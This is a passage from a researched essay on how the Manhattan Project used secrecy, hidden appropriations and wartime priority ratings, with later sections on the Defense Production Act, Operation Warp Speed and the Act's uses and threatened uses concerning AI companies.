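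Because of secrecy, nobody had emphasized which manufacturers were working for the project. A hurried survey found seven essential plants in the wrong class for gas supply. One belonged to Duriron, a valve maker where the Manhattan District had a representative. The District could control a factory's production schedule and still fail to protect its gas supply, because a different part of the War Production Board handled gas.

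The Army Service Forces arranged immediate inspections, and six of the seven plants moved into the special classes. National Carbon in Clarksburg, West Virginia, had its 2.4 million cubic feet of gas a day split between the two special classes. The seventh, a Republic Steel plant in Ohio, went into Class VII because it could use coke oven gas instead. The District did not record whether any of the plants lost gas before the correction.

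Freight was a similar problem that winter. Railroads in the eastern half of the country were in such poor condition that the Office of Defense Transportation stopped all nonessential traffic there several times. A blanket exemption for the project would have been the simplest answer, but its shipments were secret and too varied for the office to describe in an order. Over the life of the project, Tennessee alone received more than 55,000 carloads of everything from lumber to scientific instruments.

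The District therefore had to clear embargoed freight one car at a time. Its field offices reported each affected car, the District certified it, and the Army's Transportation Corps told the railroad to move it. The District noted no delays from the embargoes, so the main burden seems to have been staff time.

Canada's atomic research project, NRX, which built a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, bought much of its equipment in the United States. The District gave these purchases the same priority as its own, above every other war job, but had to conceal the Canadian connection from manufacturers and government agencies. Its officers personally expedited many of the orders and handled the applications for ratings, directives and permission to purchase. They dealt with the Canadians mostly through the Washington office of Canada's Department of Munitions and Supply, which presumably attracted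 little notice as a buyer of war goods.

The District told these stories to show how it had overcome the difficulties secrecy caused, so it may have been less inclined to record a shipment that nobody rescued. Still, the three cases suggest that secrecy usually made extra work for the project and only occasionally put its schedule at risk.

Groves put the schedule first when secrecy threatened it. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July "irrespective of the information" against him, because he considered him essential. The National Counterintelligence Center quotes Groves's view that every security decision had to serve the completion of the bomb.

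### Hiding the money

The project also needed money from Congress, which normally expects to know what it is funding. At first officials used funds that Congress had approved for broader purposes. In a memorandum to Stimson of 25 February 1945, Patterson (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945) named two sources, the appropriation for the Corps of Engineers and a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production."

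By 1944 the project needed too much money for officials to keep drawing quietly on existing funds. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, describes her reconstruction of what happened next in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Stimson, Bush and General Marshall, whose reputation carried great weight in the House, told its leaders about the bomb. They met separately with a few senators, one of whom was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and ordered not to tell his staff where he was going.

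The officials asked these leaders to hide the money and to discourage questions about it. Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production," which a reader would have taken to mean speeding up munitions. The sum was twice what Bush had estimated in December 1942 for the whole program. Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates in both houses and found nobody who questioned the item.

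By Edmondson's count, only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. The secret nearly got out when one of them talked to a reporter. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later told a historian that he had caught the member looking guilty during the conversation. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never published the story.

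A larger group knew that a secret project existed but not what it was. Patterson and Marshall had mentioned it "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations in closed, off-the-record sessions. In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee to let the War Department transfer more money into the Expediting Production fund. He said the project was most important to winning the war, the president had ordered it, and it had already cost $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

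### Keeping investigators out

The project was too large to hide completely. Patterson pointed out to Stimson that it employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting them, so members of Congress were bound to hear about it from their constituents. Members had heard rumors of great waste and expensive housing. The recruiting campaign had also made it known that something very large was going on.

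Talk was common inside the project too. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports over 1,500 leaks. Most of the leaks that security officers uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center.

The Truman Committee existed to investigate rumors of waste. According to the United States Senate, Senator Harry Truman thought of the committee in 1941 after a 10,000-mile tour of military bases, where he found contractors collecting a fixed profit however inefficient they were. The committee could issue subpoenas, and according to an oral history at the Truman Library, the threat of a subpoena and the bad publicity it would bring were enough to make senior officials testify.

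When Truman's committee decided to visit Pasco, Washington, near the Hanford plutonium works, the War Department refused to allow it. Truman asked Stimson why. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stimson would say only that the information was classified to protect national security, and Truman gave up the investigation. He could have tried to compel an answer, so the secret depended more on his trust in Stimson than on any legal barrier.

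Congressman Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, often visited Army sites to look for waste. In early 1944 he insisted on visiting the project, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later Engel wrote to Stimson about the project, and Patterson told him it had been indiscreet even to dictate such a letter to a stenographer.

On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of Congressman John Taber, with Congressman Richard Wigglesworth also present. Patterson told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He asked them to judge it by the people behind it, saying that Bush and other highly qualified men supported it, that some of the most capable companies in the country were doing the work, and that Groves spent all his time on it.

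Patterson's statement was remarkable because he had signed the May 1944 letter that put the project above every other activity in the country. He may have known more than he admitted to Engel, but either way he was asking Congress to accept the word of people it trusted instead of an explanation.

Engel replied that he had a duty to find out where public money went, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the new funds within days. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plants. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and also proposed that a small group of discreet members visit the two main sites.

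Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a few colleagues. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson found no account by Engel himself, and she advises some caution about Groves's stories.

### Secret within the government, but not from it

Officials could turn Truman and Engel away because the most senior people in the government already knew about the bomb and wanted it. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project, identifies a Top Policy Group that was meeting by December 1941. Its members were Vice President Wallace, Stimson, General Marshall, Bush and Conant. Roosevelt also stayed informed. He wrote to Groves on 29 June 1943 that he had recently reviewed the program with Bush and considered its success "of the utmost importance to the national safety."

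Major John Lansdale ran a counterintelligence group for the project from inside Army intelligence, under the cover name Investigation Review Branch. He had each of the Army's regional commands choose an officer to report to him without going through the local commander. The Manhattan District eventually had 11 branch intelligence offices around the country.

The Manhattan Project concealed its purpose from the public, its suppliers and most officials, but the president had authorized it, and the people who could overrule objections knew about it. A project hiding from its own government, such as a covert AI project, would have to hide from those people too. It could still buy pumps on ordinary terms without explaining their use. But it could not have the Army order a railroad to move its freight during an embargo, or have a cabinet secretary turn away a Senate committee, without first telling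 someone with that authority what it was doing.

The distinction is less clear for Congress, which is part of the state. The executive branch kept nearly all members of Congress from knowing what they were funding. But the leaders who controlled the appropriation did know, and they cooperated in getting the money approved without a debate.

As a senator, Truman accepted Stimson's refusal to explain the project, and as vice president he still knew no details of it. When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Truman gained the powers on which the project's priority depended, and Stimson could no longer keep the secret from him. Stimson mentioned the matter soon after Truman took office, and in a letter of 24 April he asked to discuss it "without much further delay." Truman then gave Groves, in person, what the Manhattan District described as "immediate and positive" support.

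## Whether the project needed priority powers: the historical argument

With Truman's support, the project kept its priority until the war ended. Two witnesses from inside the program thought the project could not have succeeded without that priority. But some economic historians think government controls helped American war production much less than officials believed, which gives some reason to question the witnesses' view.

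### The witnesses for necessity

James Conant made the strongest claim, saying in an October 1965 interview with Stephane Groueff, transcribed by the Nuclear Museum, that the bomb "could've never have been built" if Groves had not won top priority for workers and materials. That priority had pushed many things the fighting forces needed immediately into a lower category. Conant recalled that people close to the top of the war effort thought to the end that the project was wasting resources, and he believed they could have blocked it.

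Conant knew more about such fights than most scientists. In 1942 he served with the financier Bernard Baruch and the physicist Karl Compton on a committee that investigated the rubber shortage for Roosevelt. According to *Full Tide of War*, their report of 10 September recommended that the synthetic rubber program be "bulled through." So a week before Groves took over the bomb project, Conant had helped strengthen one of its main competitors for valves.

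He was a weaker witness on the details. He had no papers to consult, and he told Groueff that nobody could write his memories 25 years later, "except romance." He also said that the struggle over priorities had been Groves's worry, not his. His firsthand knowledge was mainly of recruiting scientists, whom he remembered pulling out of other laboratories for Los Alamos. He urged Groueff to look for a letter from someone who had protested against Groves's use of high priorities, but he didn't have one himself.

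The Manhattan District reached the same judgment in its official history. The officers who compiled the priorities volume, finished in 1947, wrote of the project's top priority standing that "without it, the project could not have succeeded." They had the files that Conant lacked, so they are much more reliable about particular orders. But they did not support this claim with an estimate of how late the project would have been without that standing. Their office had also spent the war obtaining priority, so it was unlikely to conclude that the project could have managed without it.

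Both statements cover more than AAA ratings. The District was describing the project's standing with the president and other senior officials, which also brought it metal, labor and directives. Conant spoke of manpower and materials together. Both could be right about priority in this broad sense even if the project did not need its own power to issue AAA ratings.

Vannevar Bush had made a similar case to Roosevelt in December 1942, but his, Conant's and Groves's opinions were hardly independent. Conant was Bush's alternate on the committee that oversaw the project, and Groves, who ran the Manhattan District, had reportedly drafted Bush's report.

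### A small share of war spending

The dollar amounts suggest a smaller role for priority powers. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $2 billion. The project's AAA certificates were worth $77 million, just under 4 percent of that.

The project was a small part of the war effort. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce War Production Board figures for the output of munitions, war construction and new war factories. At 1943 prices, the total was $66.1 billion in 1942, $79.8 billion in 1943 and $73.6 billion in 1944, or $219.5 billion over the three years. The project's $2 billion was about 0.9 percent of this. Its share of all war spending was smaller, because the total leaves out 1945 and soldiers' pay.

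A program of that size did not require the country to give up much, and about 96 percent of its spending had no AAA rating. But that 96 percent included wages and other costs to which a rating could not apply, as well as orders that the WPB moved forward by directive. The figure alone therefore does not show that the project could have managed with ordinary ratings and some delay.

A small share of spending can still matter if a missing item holds up something much larger. Rubber is an example from the same war. Field, an economic historian, describes how Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of the American supply of natural rubber. American munitions output was higher in 1944 than in any earlier year of the war, yet that year the military had to strip tires from vehicles at its bases in the United States and ship them to Europe. It also accepted new vehicles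 without spare tires, and some with no tires at all. A truck without tires presumably added nearly its full value to the production figures even though nobody could drive it.

Field also estimates that the rubber shortage, along with other problems such as a lack of landing craft, made it nearly impossible to invade France in 1943. He assumes that the invasion would have needed as much extra rubber as the increase in U.S. consumption from 1943 to 1944, about 222,000 long tons. Using up the entire stockpile of natural rubber would still have left the country more than 82,000 tons short. The method is rough, since other things also affected rubber consumption in 1944, but it shows how a shortage of one material could hold back a huge operation even when total output was near its peak.

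A diffusion plant needed blowers much as a truck needed tires, but no priority rating could create natural rubber that the country did not have. The bomb project, however, was often short of machine time at a particular factory, and a rating or directive could take that time from another customer.

### Did controls produce the munitions boom?

Many historians have credited government controls, especially the Controlled Materials Plan, with the success of American war production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff quote the two best-known accounts. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower," and pointed out that munitions production rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943. R. Elberton Smith, in the Army's official history of economic mobilization (1959), compared the launch of the plan to D-Day. *Full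 Tide of War* also judged the controls an extraordinary success, but added that they would have been futile if the services had not cut their programs.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to deserve this credit. Janeway used annual figures, which cannot show when during 1943 output rose. The WPB's monthly index shows that munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak in July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Separate quarterly estimates by the economist Simon Kuznets, which allowed for inefficiency in the new munitions plants, show war output rising only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

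They also ran statistical tests to find the dates when growth sped up or slowed down. Total munitions output began to grow faster in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and its growth slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. They found no acceleration when the plan took effect. Ammunition production sped up in February 1943, but that was two months before even the trial version of the plan began.

Metals were becoming easier to get. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October 1943 and steel in March 1944, and output then fell because orders fell. Although the agencies had competed for metal, in the third quarter of 1943 they passed on to their contractors only 93 percent of the carbon steel that the WPB had allotted to them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that the allotments were not worth much and that supply roughly matched demand at official prices.

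Their own explanation is that factories take time to build. A company that won a contract early in 1942 might have had to put up a plant, train workers and solve technical problems before it could deliver anything. They think markets then did much of the coordinating, and compare 1942 to the California gold rush of 1849. The government offered good prices for munitions and for the factories to make them, and companies and workers rushed in. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942. Critics had accused the aluminum company Alcoa of expanding too slowly before the war. Once the government offered it contracts with substantial profits and little risk, it built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

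Their case against Janeway is convincing, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit from the plan. When they allowed for falling unemployment, the plan was associated with faster growth in every kind of munitions except aircraft, though the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. They also acknowledge that the government was much more involved in 1942 than during the gold rush.

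Field's work on productivity poses some difficulty for both sides. The abstract of *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, or output from a given amount of labor and capital, fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) attributes the fall mainly to the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, and also describes shortages, hoarding and stop-and-start production. If he is right, the controls did not make war production dramatically more efficient, and the market did not coordinate it smoothly either.

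The wartime figures are uncertain because military goods had no ordinary market price. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24, and statisticians had no good way to tell how much of the difference came from higher quality rather than inflation. Field has more confidence in his comparison of 1941 with 1948, which he treats as peacetime years. That comparison shows a decline of 1.4 percent a year, but it does not measure how well any particular wartime control worked.

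In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Rockoff (2025) finds Field's argument persuasive and concludes that the United States converted its economy through hard work and heavy spending. Neither he nor Field tries to measure what priority ratings contributed.

### What national output can show about one project

Landon-Lane and Rockoff's argument about timing does not apply to priority ratings. The Controlled Materials Plan began after most of the growth in munitions production, but the government had been rating orders since 1940, so manufacturers worked under ratings throughout the boom.

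A priority rating is also meant to determine which orders are filled first, not to raise total output. When the Duriron Company machined valves for the bomb project ahead of valves for gasoline refineries, the project got its valves sooner, even if the company made no more valves overall. Priority powers could therefore have made a great difference to one project even if they left total munitions output unchanged or slightly reduced it by interrupting production runs.

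If national output had made steel and copper fairly plentiful by late 1943, other programs could give some up more easily, which may help explain why the Manhattan District always got the emergency allotments it asked for. The project's special claim on metal probably mattered less as the war went on.

The project's trouble with specialized suppliers, however, was worst after metal became plentiful. Economic mobilization peaked in November 1943, according to Field, but the crises at Thordarson, Fulton Sylphon, Duriron and the Hawley plant all reached their height in 1944. The District was still receiving a large share of all AAA ratings in the winter of 1944–45. Landon-Lane and Rockoff took unused steel allotments as a sign that steel was no longer very scarce. By the same reasoning, the District's continued demand for AAA ratings suggests that an early place in a factory's schedule was still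 hard to get. This evidence is only suggestive, because an AAA rating cost the project no money and its contractors were used to getting whatever they needed.

### Could the project have paid for earlier delivery?

The government had limited what a buyer could pay and, more importantly, what a manufacturer could do in return. These limits restricted the project's ability to get earlier deliveries by offering suppliers more money, even if high prices drew companies into war production.

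The Office of Price Administration (OPA) set ceilings on prices. When submarine attacks and the loss of tankers to other routes forced oil companies to move more oil by rail, which cost more, they needed OPA's approval to charge customers the difference. The government's petroleum coordinator complained that OPA was too slow. Wages had limits too, as the electricians building K-25 had found.

The rules on rated orders were probably a bigger obstacle than price ceilings for anyone hoping to pay more to get specially designed equipment sooner. Such equipment had no established price, and the government bought many war goods on contracts that covered the manufacturer's costs and added a profit.

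The imaginary valve plant from earlier can fill 10 orders a month and has nine AA-1 orders and four AA-3 orders. Suppose the last AA-3 order is the project's, and the project offers three times the normal price for delivery this month. The owner would like to accept, but a higher price is not a lawful reason to move the order up, and he could face criminal penalties if he did so.

The project could offer to pay for a night shift instead. If this raised the plant's capacity to 13 orders a month, the plant could fill all 13 right away. But if three extra AA-1 orders arrived before the plant got to the AA-3 work, they would take the capacity the project had paid for. The project would need some form of official protection to keep that capacity. Hiring the extra machinists and finding machine tools for them would also be difficult.

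Money was more useful when the District did not have to wait its turn at a factory. For example, it could buy stainless steel in small lots from warehouses, but it could not get thousands of specially made blowers that way.

Without special priority, the project would have been worse off in 1943 than a wealthy customer in peacetime, because the government had replaced bidding for earlier delivery with a ranking of orders. Conant may therefore have been right that the project needed top priority, but partly because it could not bid for faster delivery. His claim does not show that a similar project would need priority powers in an economy where it could bid freely.

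It is harder to say what would have happened if the government had left the wartime market open. The project could have afforded to bid high for the items that were holding it up. Paying double for everything rated AAA would have cost another $77 million, or less than 4 percent of its total spending. Paying five times as much would have added $308 million, about 15 percent. The true cost of outbidding everyone would have been higher, since the project also relied on directives, but the project would have been a formidable bidder for any single valve or transformer.

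But its rivals were also spending public money, and far more of it. An admiral who needed the same valve for an escort vessel could have matched the bid. Hoarding, which *Direct Controls* blamed for the failure of high government bids, would also have remained a danger. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, likewise describes wartime markets as prone to sudden shocks and bottlenecks, which governments intervene to reduce. Removing the controls in 1943 would not have restored peacetime conditions.

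The hoarding argument does not hold for every market. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's rubber purchases before Pearl Harbor, later defended his cautious buying by arguing that higher bids would have made growers hold back their stocks and wait for better prices. Field rejects this defense. Growers in Southeast Asia had plenty of spare capacity and were eager to sell, so he thinks Jones could have bought much more. By contrast, a specialized valve maker in 1944 was already short of machines and workers and could not quickly produce more at any price.

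The amount of spare capacity therefore matters at least as much as the size of the project. In May 1940 the American unemployment rate was still 10.9 percent, according to Rockoff. If scientists had been ready to build the plants then, the project could have hired idle machinists and placed orders with factories that wanted the work, and money might have been nearly enough. By the time the project placed its large orders, it was competing with a war economy in which almost everyone already had a job.

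### A bomb at all, or a bomb by August 1945

A project with ordinary ratings might still have produced a bomb, in 1946 or later, if the government had kept paying for it. The physics did not depend on a purchase rating, and suppliers would have reached the project's orders eventually, at the latest when war production ended. Conant's claim that the bomb could never have been built without top priority is therefore hard to defend if taken literally.

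Conant could have been right in a practical sense, because the government might have stopped paying for the project if it had fallen far behind. Bush had warned Roosevelt that long delays could make the project not worth continuing for use in the war. If the project's leaders had lost hope of finishing in time, they would have found it much harder to justify keeping thousands of scientists and skilled workers away from other war work.

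The case that the project needed priority to finish by August 1945 is much stronger. In December 1942 Bush estimated that, with the highest priorities, it had a good chance of producing bombs by the middle of 1945. The United States dropped its first atomic bombs in August 1945, and Japan surrendered the same month. Even with the priority Bush wanted, the project finished with almost no time to spare. It had also missed more optimistic targets. When Groueff showed Conant a wartime document with the date 1 July 1944, Conant remarked that it "was wrong by a year."

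Estimating how much longer the project would have taken without priority is difficult because the delays on separate orders do not simply add up. Suppose a plant needs barriers that will be ready in 12 months and blowers that will be ready in nine. If the blowers arrive two months late, the plant is not delayed, because the barriers are not ready yet. If they arrive five months late, the plant starts two months late.

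K-25 had a problem of this kind with its barrier. In about January 1944 American and British experts met in the Woolworth Building in New York to discuss it. Columbia University's version was not good enough, and the Americans wanted to switch to one made from nickel powder, although their deadline was only months away. Conant remembered the barrier as "a tremendous headache" and thought the British had doubted that the Americans could build the plant in time. A high rating could get nickel or machinery to the engineers sooner, but they would still have to find out which barrier worked. Until they did, getting blowers faster may not have opened the plant any sooner.

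By August 1944, though, officials were worried enough about the blowers to move 300 machinists to the Hawley plant. A low rating could have held up many other orders for months. General Electric could not schedule the project's AA-3 order in early 1943, and a year later toolmakers told Los Alamos to expect a wait of four to six months. With so many items on order and so little time left at the end, at least one such delay would very probably have held up an essential plant or the laboratory. A project with only its AA-3 rating and no directives would therefore probably not have finished by August 1945. Some of the evidence comes from cases that the Manhattan District chose to record, and the District never estimated the total delay.

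The case for letting the project issue AAA ratings without asking first is weaker. The WPB's Special Ratings Division usually issued a directive within hours, and with Roosevelt's backing the project might have obtained many of its AAA ratings that way. That would have meant more paperwork, more officials asking about the equipment and more arguments with the Navy. These problems would have been worst in late 1942 and early 1943, when Groves was trying to get the first large orders into factory schedules and the District did not yet have its branch office beside the Special Ratings Division.

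## The Defense Production Act, from 1950 to 2026

The WPB closed in November 1945. President Truman signed the Defense Production Act on 8 September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South and the United States entered the war. According to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, the Act was originally meant to let the military replenish its forces quickly.

Besides priority powers, the 1950 law gave the president authority to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group.

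The Commerce Department's new National Production Authority began that autumn with one rating, DO, and gave all DO orders equal rank, so urgent military orders did not take precedence over routine ones. In July 1951 the government brought back the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminum. Moving from the first ratings to a compulsory metals plan had taken less than a year, compared with about three years in the Second World War.

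Congress let the powers over property, prices, labor and credit expire in 1953. The surviving law forbids wage and price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution. A company today can therefore offer a supplier more money for earlier delivery, unless rated orders already fill the supplier's factory.

### What the Act permits

Title I lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them first. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who may have them and in what amounts. The government has seldom used allocation since the Cold War. One exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and gloves.

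Title III pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion of it from the 2021 pandemic relief law. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

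Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses this power to survey manufacturers. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement of one such survey, in which the bureau will ask roughly 500 manufacturers what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry.

Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies coordinate production with some protection from antitrust law. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." Trump used those words in a memorandum of 11 June 2026 about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. News that a president has "invoked" the Act can therefore mean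 several things, and often no factory has to change its schedule.

The Act applies to much more than weapons. Levin (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee that Congress had broadened the definition of national defense and made energy a strategic and critical material. The definition now includes energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. It does not mention AI, but officials could probably apply it to a military AI system or a power plant for a data center.

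### How DO and DX ratings rank orders

The Commerce Department's regulation for most industrial goods, including computer chips, uses two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of any unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of both. All DO orders have equal rank, and so do all DX orders. Each rated order also carries a symbol for its program, so DO-A1 marks a DO order for aircraft.

The rules on delivery dates, conflicts between orders of equal rank, and passing a rating down to suppliers are much the same as in 1942.

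Suppose again that a valve plant can fill 10 orders a month and has accepted six DO orders and four unrated ones for January. If a seventh DO order arrives for January, the plant must accept it and delay an unrated customer. If all 10 accepted orders were already DO orders, the plant would have to refuse the January date and offer the earliest date it could meet. But if the new order were rated DX, the plant would take it for January and delay one of the DO customers.

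Commerce can also issue a directive, which overrides even DX orders, much as WPB directives overrode AAA.

The president holds the power to rate orders, and Barack Obama delegated it to six departments, divided by subject, in a 2012 executive order. For example, the Energy Department handles energy supplies, Health and Human Services (HHS) health resources, and Commerce most manufactured goods. Commerce lets the Defense Department and some other agencies rate orders for approved programs.

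A DO rating is routine for a military contract, and the Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. DX ratings are much rarer, and within the department only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve one for a program. Secretary Robert Gates approved one in 2007 for armored trucks that protected soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs. The department also paid to expand the supply of armor steel and tires, since a DX rating could only redirect the existing supply.

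This arrangement guards against priorities inflation better than the wartime scale did. The Manhattan District could issue AAA ratings on its own judgment, whereas no field officer can now issue a DX rating that way. The drawback is that a DO rating does little for a buyer whose competitors also hold one.

### What suppliers can refuse

A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. A company that willfully breaks the rules can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, the same maximum as under the wartime metals plan.

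A company can reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It cannot charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it does not have to sell at a loss.

The Act also protects companies that put military orders first from claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over about 90 airliners that arrived an average of 80 days late during the Vietnam War, when military work had priority. A jury awarded the airline $24.5 million. In 1976 an appeals court threw out the verdict, partly because the trial judge had interpreted this protection too narrowly. The court held that it could also cover delays caused by informal government pressure, which officials had often used instead of formal ratings.

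The president must meet a stricter test to control a material throughout the civilian market. He must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in that market. The statute requires these findings only for controlling a material's "general distribution," although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on Title I in general. An ordinary DO order for pumps does not need them.

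### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines, is the best modern test of what priority ratings add. It began in May 2020 under HHS and the Defense Department and supported six vaccine candidates. Like the Manhattan Project, it backed several technical approaches at once and built factories before anyone knew which approaches would work.

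The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the program in February 2021. Officials told GAO that by December 2020 they had placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. Those companies and the makers of other drugs all needed the same chemicals, filters, pumps and disposable plastic bags. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had usually shipped within a week.

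Besides issuing priority ratings, officials listed the supplies that all six candidates needed so they could anticipate conflicts, which the Manhattan District had failed to do at Thordarson. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. The State Department sped up visas for foreign engineers who had to install equipment, and the program asked for 16 Defense Department staff to do quality control at two plants that could not hire fast enough.

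A priority rating for one company can hurt another, as happened with Pfizer. It had a large federal purchase contract but at first lacked the priority that the government had given other vaccine makers. The *New York Times* reported in December 2020 that Pfizer wanted the government to use the Act to get it about nine specialized products, including the lipids, or fatty molecules, that enclose the vaccine's active ingredient. The government agreed to help as part of a deal for another 100 million doses. In February 2021 the Biden administration extended Pfizer's priority to filling pumps and filtration units.

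The ratings also delayed other medicines. Horizon Therapeutics relied on the contract manufacturer Catalent to make Tepezza, its drug for an eye disease that can threaten sight. In December 2020 Horizon announced that government-ordered vaccine production had taken its slots at Catalent. Patients faced a shortage until supplies resumed the following April. Evidence of this kind is missing for the Manhattan Project. Horizon could provide it because the company knew what had displaced its drug and was free to say so.

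Foreign manufacturers complained too. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to let raw materials leave the United States. American officials denied banning exports, but a supplier with a long list of rated American orders might have had little left to ship. That June the White House removed the ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, none of which American regulators had authorized, so that suppliers could decide whose orders to fill first.

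Purchase guarantees probably mattered more than priority ratings to how soon Operation Warp Speed's first vaccines arrived. In July 2020 the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. In August it agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for the same number, on top of nearly $1 billion for development. Companies normally wait for trial results before producing a vaccine in bulk, because they might have to throw the doses away. The guarantees and direct funding made starting early much less risky, which a rating could not have done.

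Pfizer reached the market first, in December 2020, with a guarantee and mostly without a priority rating. But it had cut that year's production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it had trouble getting raw materials. This suggests that money was enough to get a vaccine quickly and that ratings mattered more for the number of doses. The comparison is imperfect, because Pfizer was unusually rich and had a large factory in Belgium, and its rivals' ratings may have caused some of its shortages.

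By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 percent of the 200 million they had contracted to provide by the end of March. GAO did not estimate how many of those doses resulted from the ratings. Ratings also could not prevent production mistakes. In March 2021 the public learned that a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions had contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

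### The Act's legal status in December 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, and the main powers lapsed for about six weeks. A law passed that November restored them through 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 the annual defense act extended them to 30 September 2026.

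The next extension came in a stopgap spending bill, whose text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces that date with 11 December 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that Trump signed the bill on 2 September. The Act was therefore in force on 5 December 2026, six days before it was due to expire.

Congress may well extend the act again. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, that Senate leaders were preparing a package of stopgap funding, the defense bill and other measures. The last two extensions were passed in bills of this kind.

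In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and might narrow the president's power to rate orders. As of August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) separately proposed the 2031 date in June.

If the Act lapsed, the military would still have priority powers, but a civilian program with no military buyer would have much less legal authority to rely on. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to keep military orders moving. One of them, a section of the 1948 draft law, covers goods for the armed forces. It was also written to cover the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the Manhattan Project's work.

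### Uses and threatened uses on AI

The first major use of the Act on AI came on 30 October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior). Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

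Critics doubted that a law about industrial production let the government require ongoing reports on software. Supporters pointed to the law's broad wording on gathering information and to decades of surveys of manufacturers. The courts never settled the question. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

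In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to go much further when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted. The company would not drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to do so. The department had also threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

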